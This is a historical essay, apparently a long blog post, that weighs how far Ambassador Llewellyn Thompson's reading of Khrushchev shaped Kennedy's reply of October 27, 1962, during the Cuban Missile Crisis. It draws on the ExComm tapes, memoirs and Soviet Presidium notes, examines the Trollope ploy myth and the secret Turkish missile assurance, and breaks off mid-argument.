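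The blogger probably slipped in attributing the most famous sentence of Thompson's advice to someone else. The blogger also dates the meeting to October 26 and describes the second letter as a threat to hit back if the Americans invaded, which is not what Khrushchev wrote. Bundy, who was at the table and knew both men's voices, attributed the line to Thompson. Thompson made the same point about the public letter shortly afterward, and Kennedy credited the view to "Tommy". McCone was arguing that evening for accepting the trade and attaching a threat to it.

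The printed versions of the morning meeting also differ in places. In Bundy's version, Kennedy says of the Turkish demand, "That wasn't in the letter we received, was it?" In Macmillan's excerpts, he says that it "wasn't clear in the letter", as if he thought the first letter might have hinted at Turkey. At the meeting, Bundy praises a reply framed by "Bob", whom one editor identifies as Robert Kennedy and another as McNamara. These differences don't change what Thompson argued, but they are a good reason not to put much weight on any single word attributed to him.

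### From the two letters to the advice

Most of Thompson's evidence was also available to his colleagues. Khrushchev had proposed milder terms the night before, and even in his public letter he blamed the crisis on an American threat to Cuba. The abridged transcript has no remark by Thompson that day about the ice show, the farewell talk or any other meeting with Khrushchev. His only claim that his colleagues could not check was that Khrushchev had written the first letter himself and cleared it with nobody.

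Thompson then used his acquaintance with Khrushchev to rank Khrushchev's aims. He concluded that Khrushchev needed to be able to claim that he had saved Cuba, and that Turkey was an extra. From the two letters alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded instead that Khrushchev wanted as much as he could get, or that he wanted the Americans to feel what it was like to have missiles next door. Thompson's conclusion fits his cables, which describe a man who made loud commitments and then looked for a way out that would hide his retreat.

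But the same cables describe a man who hated to be seen backing down, and dropping a public demand within a day or two would be a very visible retreat. Kennedy raised essentially this objection, though he knew Khrushchev far less well than Thompson did. Thompson answered that Khrushchev would be the one explaining the outcome, and that he had already described it in a way that made the pledge on Cuba a victory. This was a good answer because it rested on the same text that Kennedy was citing against Thompson.

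Thompson also had evidence against his own ranking. At the farewell talk in July, Khrushchev had proposed giving up Soviet missiles for American bases, so the grievance predated Kreisky's speech. Thompson apparently did not mention that conversation on October 27. He may have thought it unimportant, since Khrushchev had complained about American bases for years without making anything depend on them, but Kennedy had reason to want to know about it.

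Thompson said there was "still a chance", and that Khrushchev could get away with the claim about Cuba "if he wants to". Thompson did not estimate the odds or say that Khrushchev would accept. Kennedy was certain that Khrushchev would bring up Turkey again. The two men could disagree about the odds and still agree to send the letter, as long as sending it did not rule out a trade afterward.

Thompson wanted Kennedy to answer the first letter and keep quiet about Turkey. A chance that Khrushchev would settle for the pledge does not by itself show that mentioning the Jupiters would do harm. Thompson's advice also depended on his claim that Khrushchev had raised his demands because he thought the Americans were weakening, and would hold out for them if the Americans seemed willing to agree. His main support for this claim that morning was Kreisky's speech, but he had no evidence that Khrushchev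 had read it.

Bundy had raised the possibility that Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him, and that evening Thompson still counted this as one of two likely explanations. If it was true, what Khrushchev needed to be able to say mattered much less, because he was no longer deciding alone. Thompson also knew much less about the Presidium than about Khrushchev.

### The draft and the news about the U-2

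Once Kennedy had agreed to try, the argument turned to wording. Bundy said they had to give Khrushchev something to get him back on the track of the first letter. Robert Kennedy disliked Stevenson's draft, which he found "rather defensive" and too much about NATO. He wanted to tell Khrushchev, in effect, that they accepted his first offer and would be glad to discuss the second later. Sorensen liked this formula but worried that it might sound like an ultimatum. Bundy said that what mattered was accepting "how we read last night's telegram". This was an accurate description of their plan, since the telegram did not contain a clear offer.

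Kennedy was still doubtful. "Tommy isn't so sure," he said of Thompson, but he was certain that Khrushchev would come back, so he insisted that the letter end with a demand to stop work on the sites. According to the JFK Library's summary record, he also added an offer to discuss the Soviets' public proposals. When Robert Kennedy suggested that the others finish the letter without the president there to pick at it, the room laughed for some time. The president sent Robert to settle the text with Stevenson.

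At the start of the meeting, McNamara had reported that one reconnaissance plane was overdue and others had met ground fire. Much later, while the group was discussing how to approach the Turks, Robert Kennedy asked what the rush was. McNamara told him that a U-2 had been shot down. Robert Kennedy asked whether the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson of the Air Force, was dead, and Taylor said the body was in the plane.

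For a while the group disagreed about whether the plane had come down on land or in the water, whether it was flying in or out, and whether Havana had announced the loss, but they believed that Soviet crews manned the anti-aircraft missile sites. U. Alexis Johnson, a deputy under secretary of state, said that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire on its own, but that a Russian crew firing a missile was "not any accident".

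President Kennedy called it "much of an escalation" and asked how they could explain it after Khrushchev's message the night before. McNamara said he did not know how to interpret it, somebody suggested that the Soviets felt they had to respond, and the talk turned to retaliation. Thompson was there to answer this kind of question, but he does not speak at this point in the abridged transcript. He gave his explanation later, when Kennedy was out of the room.

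Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, gives the impression that the shoot-down came before the reply. Bundy and Blight show that when the news arrived, President Kennedy had already approved answering the first letter and had sent his brother to Stevenson with the draft. So fear after the shoot-down cannot explain why the president accepted Thompson's advice. If anything, the shoot-down gave him a reason to abandon it, since the Soviets now seemed to be acting more aggressively than a leader looking for a way out would want.

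### The evening: Thompson asks for more pressure

Kennedy then left the room for a long time, and support for the reply began to weaken. McNamara reasoned that American planes would keep drawing fire, so the United States must be ready to attack Cuba quickly. He said the attack would have to be all-out and would almost certainly lead to an invasion, and that the Soviets would then probably strike the Jupiters in Turkey. NATO would have to respond militarily, he said. "Somewhere," said Thompson, and McNamara agreed. McNamara wanted to defuse the Jupiters before any attack to give the Soviets less reason to hit Turkey.

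Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why they did not make the trade if they were willing to give up the missiles in Turkey anyway. Ball said he would accept Khrushchev's offer and did not think it would wreck NATO. McCone also wanted to accept it, with a threat to destroy the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired again. McNamara had reread Khrushchev's first letter and decided that it was "twelve pages of fluff" that never proposed taking the missiles out of Cuba.

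McNamara's denial that Khrushchev had made an offer on October 26 challenged Thompson's main piece of evidence. Without an offer, there was nothing to bring Khrushchev back to. Thompson never answered McNamara directly in the printed exchanges. He told the group that he could not believe a trade was necessary, because Khrushchev had been "willing to take this other line" the night before, which assumed that there had been an offer. The explicit terms that Scali passed on from Fomin were a better answer, but only if Fomin spoke for Khrushchev.

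Thompson argued more broadly that any hint of accepting the trade was very dangerous unless Kennedy had irrevocably decided to bomb. Johnson asked him whether somebody was forcing Khrushchev to raise his terms or Khrushchev was just trying for more, knowing that he could always go back. Thompson replied that either Khrushchev had been overruled, or he and his colleagues had been misled by Kreisky and by Walter Lippmann, a Washington columnist who on October 25 had publicly proposed trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba.

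In the transcript, Thompson then says, "These boys are beginning to give way. Let's push harder." He seems to be imitating the Soviets talking about the Americans. He had just said that Khrushchev's circle took the column and the speech for signs of American weakness, and he went on to say that "they'll change their minds" if the United States kept up forceful action. In a transcript without quotation marks, the lines are easy to mistake for his own judgment of the Soviets and his own advice.

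Thompson wanted more force. He mentioned stopping a Soviet ship or destroying an anti-aircraft missile site, and said that destroying a site would kill some Russians. When Dillon asked whether he would rather threaten to destroy all the sites or destroy one, Thompson said he was inclined to take out one, because he did not recommend an ultimatum. Johnson told them, "You warhawks ought to get together."

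A week earlier, Thompson had preferred an ultimatum to an attack without warning. The cases differ somewhat, since he had then been discussing a strike on all the nuclear missiles, and the Soviets had now fired first. Still, he was proposing to kill Soviet soldiers to convince Khrushchev that the Americans were not weakening, while hoping that Khrushchev would accept a face-saving settlement. In what the transcript preserves, he did not explain why Khrushchev would find it easier to back down after losing a missile crew.

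McCone read out a protest letter that threatened action but also took up the Turkish offer. Thompson said these two purposes conflicted, because if they wanted Khrushchev to accept the terms of his first letter, they should give no sign that they were ready to talk about Turkey. Johnson kept arguing with him about the trade, then asked which had impressed him most that day, Khrushchev's first letter, his second, or the shooting down of the U-2. Thompson said the U-2. Johnson replied that everybody would say that, and that the same kind of action was what would impress Khrushchev.

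When Kennedy came back, Bundy told him there was a substantial difference of opinion and asked Thompson to describe it. Ball and McNamara were apparently away drafting their rival messages, and Thompson admitted that he could not put McNamara's view as well as McNamara could. He said Kennedy could either proceed on the basis that he had decided to attack Cuba or try to get Khrushchev back to the peaceful solution. If Kennedy chose the second, Thompson said, he should give no indication of accepting the deal on Turkey. Thompson called that deal, "missiles for missiles, plane for plane, technician for technician", clearly unacceptable because it would leave the Russians installed in Cuba.

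Thompson also told Kennedy that Khrushchev's first letter showed the Soviets were quite worried. He thought Lippmann and perhaps Kreisky had then made them think they could get more, so they had "upped the price" and "upped the action". He advised Kennedy to step up American action in turn, bring the Soviets back to the first letter without mentioning Turkey, and "keep the heat on". He added that publishing Khrushchev's first proposal would help with public opinion.

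This explanation accounted for both the second letter and the U-2, which nobody else's had done. But it treated the shoot-down as a deliberate move by Moscow, and nobody in the room could know that. Thompson also presented the choice one-sidedly, mentioning Ball's proposal to accept the trade and end the crisis only to reject it. In the abridged transcript, he does not tell Kennedy that he favored destroying a missile site, though he had told Dillon so.

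Kennedy asked when Kreisky and Lippmann had made their suggestions. He said they should of course try Thompson's route first, and that they were already doing so in the letter. But he still wanted to talk to NATO about the Turkish missiles. If it came out that he had invaded Cuba when he could have traded the missiles away, he said, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

Kennedy did not order a strike on the site. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), at nine o'clock that night he approved the call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 personnel and 300 troop carriers, partly to keep the pressure on. He wanted to wait through Sunday. If the Soviets or Cubans fired on the planes again and he had no satisfactory answer, he would consider taking out all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday.

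Thompson said little at that last meeting. When Robert Kennedy argued against telling the NATO ambassadors that Washington might deal on Turkey, Thompson warned that it would become public. He also brought up a telegram from Raymond Hare, the ambassador in Turkey. The president told him to reply that they were trying to get the Russians back to the first letter, but that if this failed they might have to return to the Jupiters, and would then want the idea to come from the Turks and NATO. "All right, we'll get that," said Thompson. He had argued against the trade all day and now had instructions to prepare the way for it. Robert Kennedy had already partly conceded it in secret by giving the Soviet ambassador the Jupiter assurance.

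### The reply of 8:05 p.m.

By then the State Department had cabled the reply to Moscow. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*, Kennedy (1962) welcomed Khrushchev's wish for a prompt solution and demanded that, before anything else, work on the bases stop and the Soviets make all weapons in Cuba "capable of offensive use" inoperable under United Nations arrangements. If they did this promptly, his representatives in New York could work out a permanent solution that weekend.

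Kennedy then set out Khrushchev's proposals "as I read your letter". Khrushchev would remove the weapons from Cuba under United Nations observation and send no more. In return, the United States would end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion, once adequate United Nations arrangements were in place to ensure that the Soviets carried out and kept these commitments. Kennedy was confident that other countries in the hemisphere would give the same assurances.

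Khrushchev's first letter was vague about what the Soviets would do. Kennedy added the explicit withdrawal that Fomin had mentioned and the outside inspection from the public message, then presented the result to Khrushchev as Khrushchev's own proposal and called it generally acceptable. If Khrushchev agreed, he would be conceding considerably more than he had offered, but he could tell the world that he had obtained a promise not to invade Cuba, as Thompson thought he needed to do.

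Kennedy's reply partly addressed Khrushchev's second letter, although it was later nicknamed the Trollope ploy for supposedly ignoring it. An article on History News Network calls the ploy a myth invented to hide the real bargain over Turkey. Kennedy wrote that a settlement would let the two sides work toward a more general arrangement on "other armaments", as Khrushchev had proposed in public, and that he was prepared to consider useful proposals with his allies, but he did not name Turkey. This is probably the offer that, according to the summary record, he added to the draft himself. It resembles Thompson's suggestion that they discuss the Turkish matter later.

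The ending was also largely Kennedy's. That afternoon he had read out a draft in which "the first ingredient, let me emphasize," was a halt to the work, and those words stayed in the final text. He warned that prolonging the discussion by linking Cuba to wider questions of European and world security would intensify the crisis and gravely endanger the peace. He did not mention the U-2.

Kennedy partly addressed Thompson's complaint about the planes and technicians. The phrase about weapons capable of offensive use was broad enough to cover the Il-28 bombers as well as the missiles, but Kennedy did not ask for the technicians to leave. Jenny Thompson later wrote to Beach Combing that her father had also persuaded Kennedy to have Khrushchev remove some of the aircraft, though the claim there rests on her word.

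The embassy had cabled instructions to deliver the message to the highest Soviet official available. Officials in Washington also gave the text to the Soviet embassy and released it to the press, so by that night anybody could read that Khrushchev had written an earlier letter and that Kennedy was ready to settle on what he described as its terms. Thompson had wanted to publish Khrushchev's letter as well, which would have let readers compare the two and see how much of the offer was Kennedy's.

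## How far Thompson's word moved Kennedy

Khrushchev accepted President Kennedy's terms on the morning of October 28. Within weeks, the journalists Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett wrote in the Saturday Evening Post that Robert Kennedy had "dreamed up the 'Trollope Ploy'" of answering Khrushchev's first letter. They did not credit Thompson. The name refers to Anthony Trollope, a Victorian novelist whose young women may take a squeeze of the hand for a marriage proposal. President Kennedy had likewise treated Khrushchev's vague letter as a firm offer.

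In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library from 1977 to 2000, traces the later versions of the claims, which changed a good deal over the years.

| Year | Who told the story | Who got the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Alsop and Bartlett | Robert Kennedy |
| 1965 | Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian and former Kennedy aide | Robert Kennedy |
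| 1965 | Sorensen | The president, who left the wording to his brother and Sorensen |
| 1969 | Robert Kennedy, in *Thirteen Days* | Himself, with support from Sorensen and others |
| 1987 | Welch and Blight | Several advisers, with Thompson persuading the president |
| 2003 | McNamara, in the film *The Fog of War* | Thompson |
| 2010 | Sorensen | Thompson |

Rusk split the credit. He thought Thompson had suggested the idea and Robert Kennedy had first "brought it out at the table".

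*The Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), written by Thompson's children, reports that Rusk called him "our Russian in the room", and The Foreign Service Journal (2018) credits Rusk with calling him "the unsung hero of the Cuban missile crisis". Welch and Blight found that many former ExComm members had come to share that view and thought he was the only one who had gauged the Soviet position accurately. But all these people knew that Khrushchev had accepted. An adviser who says "there's still a chance" looks much wiser once events prove him right, and his colleagues may then remember him as more certain, and more influential, than he was. Rickert, who wrote the Foreign Service Journal review and had once been Thompson's aide in Moscow, concedes that this contribution is perhaps the hardest of Thompson's career to document.

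### Memories and tapes

On the tapes, Thompson defends the idea of answering Khrushchev's first letter only after several others have proposed it. Within minutes of hearing about the second letter, Bundy told Kennedy he would reply that he preferred to deal with the "interesting proposals of last night". In the afternoon Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, suggested accepting the first letter without mentioning Turkey. Sorensen then proposed trying the private route for a day or two. Thompson told Kennedy "I don't agree, Mr. President" after that, and Robert Kennedy offered the formula that Sorensen and Bundy praised as his later in the discussion.

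Robert Kennedy's claim in *Thirteen Days* gives him too much credit, as Welch and Blight pointed out in 1987. Historians have not entirely abandoned it. Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, published by History News Network, responds to a 2019 article by Matthew Hayes that again presents Robert Kennedy as the president's "indispensable partner".

The claim that Thompson originated the idea has a similar problem. His daughters rest it mainly on a telephone interview with Sorensen, which the National Security Archive published as *Sorensen interview with Jenny and Sherry* (2010). Sorensen told them that he and Robert Kennedy immediately agreed when their father said, "I suggest we ignore the second letter and answer the 1st." In *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Thompson and Thompson acknowledge that Sorensen introduces the idea on the tapes, but they reply that many of the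 important conversations went unrecorded, so historians should not rely on the tapes alone.

That warning is fair, and Rusk's version fits it, since Thompson could have suggested the idea to him privately before anyone raised it in the meeting. But Sorensen described Thompson making the suggestion at the cabinet table, where Kennedy's recorder was running. Sorensen could still be right, because the recorder missed some of the discussion, including whatever people said while the morning reel ran out.

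Sorensen's memory was not very reliable by then. Thompson's daughters had to remind him that he had written about Thompson's presence at an Oval Office meeting that evening, and he was unsure whether Thompson had been at the Vienna summit. In his favor, he was giving away credit for a suggestion that he himself makes on the tape, which people seldom do by mistake. But he was talking to Thompson's daughters. I would believe him that Thompson's support had mattered to him, but I would not rely on him for who spoke first.

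McNamara's version in *The Fog of War*, Errol Morris's documentary, is the best known. He tells it as a short dialogue in which Thompson urges the president to answer the softer message, Kennedy says that would get them nowhere, and Thompson tells him he is wrong. The recorded exchange has the same shape, and McNamara was right that Thompson contradicted the president to his face. He changed the rest in ways that make it a better story:

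- Kennedy did not simply dismiss the first letter. He said the United States would have to take its missiles out of Turkey, because Khrushchev had made that demand in public.
- Thompson did not say Kennedy was wrong about Khrushchev. He said he disagreed and thought there was "still a chance".
- Kennedy was not won over. A minute or so later he was still asking how Khrushchev could take the missiles out if the Americans did nothing about Turkey.

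McNamara also left out that he had denied that evening that Khrushchev's first letter was an offer at all, so he did not then accept the premise of the advice he later admired. In History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*, Stern objects to McNamara's claim in the film that he was Kennedy's main ally in keeping the country out of war. On the tapes, McNamara urges a dawn attack on the site that had shot down the U-2. He had less excuse than most for repeating the old story, since he, Bundy and a few other advisers had admitted in Time magazine in 1982 that it was false, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan in WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories*.

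### What Kennedy expected

Stern's main objection is that Kennedy never believed in the plan, agreed to it "largely to placate unyielding ExComm opposition", and ended the crisis by secretly trading the missiles in Turkey. He rejects the claim in Blight and Welch's 1990 book *On the Brink* that Thompson "certainly persuaded the President" that the plan might work.

Blight had been more careful in 1987, when he and Bundy wrote in their commentary on the transcript that Kennedy "appears never to have quite believed" Khrushchev would settle for the pledge on Cuba alone. Stern agrees, and Kennedy's own words support them. After Thompson had made his case, Kennedy said they could "try this thing" but that Khrushchev would come back to them about Turkey. Later in the same meeting, after hearing that the U-2 had been shot down, he still said they should try Thompson's route first and then talk to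 NATO about the Turkish missiles.

Kennedy had good reasons for doubt. Ball reported that afternoon that the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations had spoken to U Thant about the two letters. The ambassador said Khrushchev had meant the private one to reduce tension, and the public one contained the real proposal. Kennedy had been saying the same since the morning. The ambassador might have been bargaining, or might not have known Khrushchev's mind, but Thompson had no comparable statement from a Soviet official to support his view.

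Blight's abridgment also makes Thompson's argument look more decisive than a fuller version does. It quotes the exchange up to the president reminding his brother that Khrushchev sent the first letter the night before, then summarizes the next discussion. Stern quotes a few more lines from the tapes, in which Robert Kennedy said it was "certainly conceivable" that they could get Khrushchev back to his first offer and that they should not abandon it. The president then said, "All right," and agreed to send the letter. The last push before he gave in came from his brother, who used Thompson's argument but lacked Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev.

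I find Stern less convincing on why Kennedy agreed. The tapes preserve Kennedy's doubts, but Stern infers that he agreed to keep his advisers happy, since Kennedy never says so. Kennedy may instead have agreed because he wanted the allies to come to see the trade as wise, which would take time. Earlier that afternoon Bundy had told him that if he was sure a trade was the best way out, he should send an immediate personal telegram accepting it. Kennedy declined because he did not want to accept over the opposition of Turkey and NATO, and said he would rather go to a total blockade.

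So Kennedy could not do what he thought would work, at least not that day. He still had to send Khrushchev something, and a letter on the terms of the first offer would not offend any ally. If Khrushchev refused, Kennedy could go to NATO having tried the alternative. He therefore had a sensible reason to send the letter even if he thought it would probably fail.

The main drawback of testing Thompson's reading was the delay. Kennedy complained that Khrushchev could reply that he was glad to settle Cuba and then ask about Turkey, which would hang them up for three days while work on the missiles went on. "For three weeks!" said Dillon. Kennedy therefore kept insisting that the letter demand a halt to the work, so that if Thompson was wrong, the days spent finding out would not leave Khrushchev with more missiles ready to fire.

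Blight wrote that Kennedy was keenly aware of the consequences of being wrong, since a trade he had turned down would look better as the war that followed grew worse. Thompson talked mostly about how likely Khrushchev was to accept, while Kennedy thought more about what would happen if Khrushchev refused. Thompson knew Khrushchev better, but that did not make him a better judge of the consequences of a refusal.

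### The private assurance on Turkey

After the long afternoon meeting, Kennedy asked a few people into the Oval Office. According to Stern, they were McNamara, Ball, Bundy, Robert Kennedy, Rusk, Sorensen, Thompson, and McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. The president told them that his brother was about to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and asked what Robert should say.

The group agreed that Robert Kennedy should warn Dobrynin that military action was imminent and offer the pledge not to invade Cuba. The president kept pressing for something on the Turkish missiles. Rusk then proposed what became the Jupiter assurance, in which Robert Kennedy would tell Dobrynin that the United States could not accept a public exchange but that the president was prepared to remove the missiles once the crisis was over. The offer would be void if the Soviets ever mentioned it. The group quickly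 accepted the proposal.

In *Thirteen Days* Robert Kennedy gives a milder version of what he told Dobrynin, which was that the president had ordered the missiles out some time ago and that they would be gone soon after the crisis. Welch and Blight doubt that there had been any such order. They argue that if there had been, the ExComm would not have spent hours on how to handle the Turks, and nobody on the tapes mentions one. The president had wanted the missiles out and had accepted a delay. By presenting a concession as an old decision, Robert Kennedy could give the Soviets what they had asked for and still deny that he had traded for it.

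The word "trade" may therefore be slightly too strong. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, calls the offer a "hedged promise". The Americans could have broken it, and a public Soviet complaint would have released them from it. But Kennedy had offered to do what Khrushchev's second letter demanded, and he made the offer on the same evening he sent a letter that did not name Turkey.

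Thompson had argued all day against giving the Soviets any sign that Kennedy would talk about Turkey. The assurance was such a sign, though it was private and came with a threat. According to Stern's list, Thompson was in the room when the others accepted it, and there is no record that he objected. Sorensen had apparently written that Thompson was invaluable in preparing Robert Kennedy for the meeting, but when Thompson's daughters asked Sorensen what their father had said, he could not remember.

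The secrecy may have satisfied Thompson. He had mostly objected to a public trade, or to a formal one that left Soviet planes and technicians in Cuba, and a private promise to remove obsolete missiles later avoided both problems. He may also have seen that the president had made up his mind. Either way, he knew about the assurance when he warned at nine o'clock that anything they told the NATO ambassadors would become public, and a leak would have threatened the secret arrangement as well as NATO.

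Much of the ExComm did not know this. Welch and Blight report that Taylor and Nitze were never told that Robert Kennedy had met Dobrynin that evening. The president deliberately misled others. On October 28 he telephoned former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and told them that Khrushchev had gone back to his earlier terms. Eisenhower, who had dealt with Khrushchev himself, asked whether the Soviets had attached any other conditions. Kennedy said no, apart from the pledge not to invade Cuba.

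This deception had a lot to do with the later quarrel over credit. Because the public did not know about the assurance on Turkey, Khrushchev seemed to have given up his demand in response to a clever letter, and whoever had thought of the letter seemed to have ended the crisis. Robert Kennedy benefited from this first and Thompson later. Judging whether the assurance changed Khrushchev's decision requires Soviet evidence, but President Kennedy thought it worth giving, and he would have had little reason to give it if he had trusted Thompson's reading of Khrushchev.

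### The plan that only three men knew

Kennedy also prepared a fallback in case Thompson's reading proved wrong. Rusk revealed it in a letter to Blight in February 1987. Kennedy had told Rusk to telephone Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement for U Thant to make, proposing that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey and the Soviets remove theirs from Cuba. Cordier was to give it to U Thant only after a further signal from Washington. Khrushchev accepted the next morning, and Rusk never sent the signal.

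The plan dealt with the objection that had stopped Kennedy from accepting a trade that afternoon. He would be agreeing to a request from the United Nations rather than giving way to Khrushchev, and his allies might forgive that more easily. Stern adds that the Soviets would have found it very difficult to reject a supposedly neutral plan once the Americans had accepted it.

Rusk believed that only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known. Blight's colleagues read Rusk's letter aloud at a conference on the crisis at Hawk's Cay, Florida, in March 1987. In the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, Ball recalls that everyone there, including some of Kennedy's top advisers, was astonished. Ball had thought of himself as Rusk's alter ego, but Rusk had not told him either.

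The story depends on Rusk's memory of one telephone call nearly a quarter of a century earlier, since Cordier had died and nobody has produced the statement. Rusk had no obvious reason to invent the story, though, and the plan matches what Kennedy says on the tapes about NATO and the Turks. Even so, Kennedy had arranged to be able to make a public trade without committing himself to one, and that same night he was also calling up air reserve squadrons and discussing strikes for Monday. Welch and Blight conclude that he would have traded if the alternative was military action, which seems likely but goes beyond what Rusk wrote. Bernstein cautioned in 1980 that the documents then available did not settle what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

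### What Thompson did change

There is little evidence that Thompson persuaded Kennedy in the sense of changing what he expected Khrushchev to do, and a good deal of evidence against it. Kennedy kept predicting that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again, and he made two arrangements in case that happened. Thompson may still have moved him a little. If Kennedy had raised his estimate of the plan's chances from one in twenty to one in five, he would still have predicted failure, and we could not tell the difference from the tapes. But Thompson did not persuade him in the sense that McNamara's story suggests.

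Thompson has a better claim to have helped get the letter sent. Bundy and Sorensen had both proposed it but had no answer to Kennedy's objection that Khrushchev could not drop a public demand. Sorensen said only that there was "always a chance". Thompson explained that Khrushchev could drop the demand by telling his own side he had saved Cuba, and Kennedy immediately began trying out an ending for the letter.

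The evidence that Thompson influenced Kennedy is suggestive but not conclusive. Nearly everyone in the room wanted to answer the first letter, Robert Kennedy was pressing for it, and the president was not ready to accept the second. He might well have sent much the same letter without Thompson there. I would guess that Thompson made the decision easier and somewhat quicker.

Thompson could also have influenced the decision by giving other people an authority to cite. Blight leans toward this explanation, writing that Thompson's flat contradiction of the president led Robert Kennedy, Bundy and Sorensen to insist more strongly that Thompson might be right. The effect is hard to measure because Bundy had been insisting since the morning. But Bundy chose Thompson to explain the disagreement to Kennedy that evening, when he could have done it himself.

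Kennedy twice told the others that "Tommy" disagreed with him, and both times he added that he still expected Khrushchev to insist on Turkey. He treated Thompson's disagreement as a reason to test Khrushchev's first letter before giving it up, which he could do without believing Thompson was right.

Thompson had much less success with the other half of his advice, that Kennedy should give no sign of being willing to make a deal over the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy offered in the letter to discuss "other armaments," had his brother promise Dobrynin that the missiles would be removed, and had Rusk arrange for U Thant to propose a trade if the promise was not enough.

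## Whether Thompson read Khrushchev correctly

Thompson's colleagues could not check most of what he told them about Khrushchev, but historians can now check some of it. Vladimir Malin, a senior Communist Party official, took notes at the Presidium's meetings during the crisis, and another official, Aleksei Serov, sometimes took fuller ones. Thomas Blanton, in an introduction for the Cold War International History Project (2024), calls Malin's notes the closest thing to the ExComm tapes we are likely to get from the Soviet side.

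Malin's notes are much less detailed than the tapes. He often listed the speakers and then wrote down their remarks without showing who made which, so one that sounds like Khrushchev's may sometimes be a colleague's.

### Who stood behind the first letter

Thompson was right that Khrushchev had written the first letter himself. According to *Unsung Mediator*, a study of U Thant's part in the crisis, Khrushchev dictated the letter on October 26.

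Thompson was mostly wrong that the letter had gone out without clearances. Khrushchev had called a Presidium meeting on October 25 to discuss how to answer Kennedy. In Malin's notes, the CPSU (Soviet Communist Party) Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), Khrushchev puts the bargain in words meant for Kennedy: "You give a commitment not to touch Cuba". In return, the Soviets would dismantle the missile sites and let United Nations inspectors verify it. Serov's version, the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), ends with every member endorsing the idea. Khrushchev's colleagues had therefore approved the substance before he dictated the letter, though it is less clear whether anyone else read the finished text.

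The Presidium had also approved much clearer terms than Khrushchev put in the letter, which left out the dismantling of the missiles and the inspectors. McNamara had a point when he dismissed the letter as fluff, but there was an offer behind it. Whether Fomin spoke for Khrushchev when he met Scali matters less than it seemed to, because the terms he described were close to what the Presidium had accepted.

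On October 25, Khrushchev was less chastened than Thompson imagined him to be on October 27. He told his colleagues that the Americans were frightened, and joked that Kennedy was sleeping with a wooden knife, the kind a man takes on his first bear hunt to clean his trousers. He suggested removing the SS-4s but leaving other missiles, and thought the SS-4s could return later if necessary. He expected the bargain to save Cuba for two or three years.

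Thompson was right that Khrushchev was looking for a way out and would present it as the rescue of Cuba. Khrushchev had settled on that way out before anyone in Washington read his letter. But he saw it as a reasonable trade that might not last, and the ExComm would have been alarmed to hear him talk about sending the missiles back.

### Why Khrushchev asked for Turkey

The notes for October 27, the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), refute Thompson's suggestion that Khrushchev's colleagues might have overruled him. Malin recorded that all the comrades supported Khrushchev's proposal. Khrushchev then dictated the second letter, and the Presidium ordered it broadcast that afternoon.

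Thompson's other explanation, that Khrushchev thought the Americans were weakening, comes closer. Khrushchev asked whether the Americans could attack right away and answered, "I think they will not bring themselves to do it." (Malin did not note who said this, but it is part of the case Khrushchev was making.) He thought they had meant to settle accounts with Cuba but had since changed their minds. He told the Presidium that the Soviets should not be obstinate and would have to satisfy the Americans about the SS-4s. He added that if the Soviets also got rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious", though he left Pakistan out of the letter.

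Thompson was very nearly right, but Khrushchev seems to have based his judgment on the five days that had passed since Kennedy's speech without an attack. Malin's notes do not mention Kreisky or Lippmann, whom Thompson had blamed. The notes are brief, though, so Khrushchev may have had the two men in mind.

If Khrushchev had been reacting to talk of a trade, Kennedy could have discouraged him by keeping quiet about Turkey. If he was reacting to the absence of an attack, silence about Turkey would have done little, and Kennedy would have had to make him fear one again. The notes therefore support Thompson's call to "keep the heat on" better than they support his insistence on giving no sign of interest in a trade.

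Kennedy was also right that the public letter was now the Soviet position, since the whole Presidium had approved it. Thompson had doubted Kennedy on this point.

### Whether the pledge on Cuba was enough

By the next morning Khrushchev had given up on a public trade. A Soviet missile had brought down the U-2, and Castro had written to warn him that an American attack was close. The *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) record how Khrushchev described his reaction to Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, two days later. He said Castro had proposed that the Soviets start a nuclear war, which left the Soviet leaders "completely aghast", although Castro had proposed it for the case of an American invasion. Khrushchev said they could not be certain that the Americans would hold off, so they had to act quickly.

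The hardest question about Thompson's advice is whether Khrushchev was ready to settle for the pledge on Cuba before he heard of the Jupiter assurance. The notes for October 28, the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), suggest he was. He opened the meeting by saying he had agreed to dismantle the missile sites, and began dictating the letter to Kennedy. The notes mention Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy only in the continuation of the meeting. *Unsung Mediator* gives the same order of events, with Khrushchev telling the Presidium that "we must retreat" before the report arrived.

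The report, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, contained more than the assurance. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the first letter and the president's reply could be a suitable basis for a settlement. He warned that if American planes returned fire, a chain reaction might follow, and that if the United States bombed the missile sites, the Soviets would surely respond somewhere in Europe. He mentioned generals who were "itching for a fight". He asked for an answer by the next day, but called this a request, not an ultimatum.

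Robert Kennedy had not yet mentioned Turkey when Dobrynin asked about it. Kennedy replied that if Turkey was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulties. He said the president would need four or five months to get the missiles out and could say nothing about it in public because that would tear NATO apart.

There is good evidence that this mattered in Moscow:

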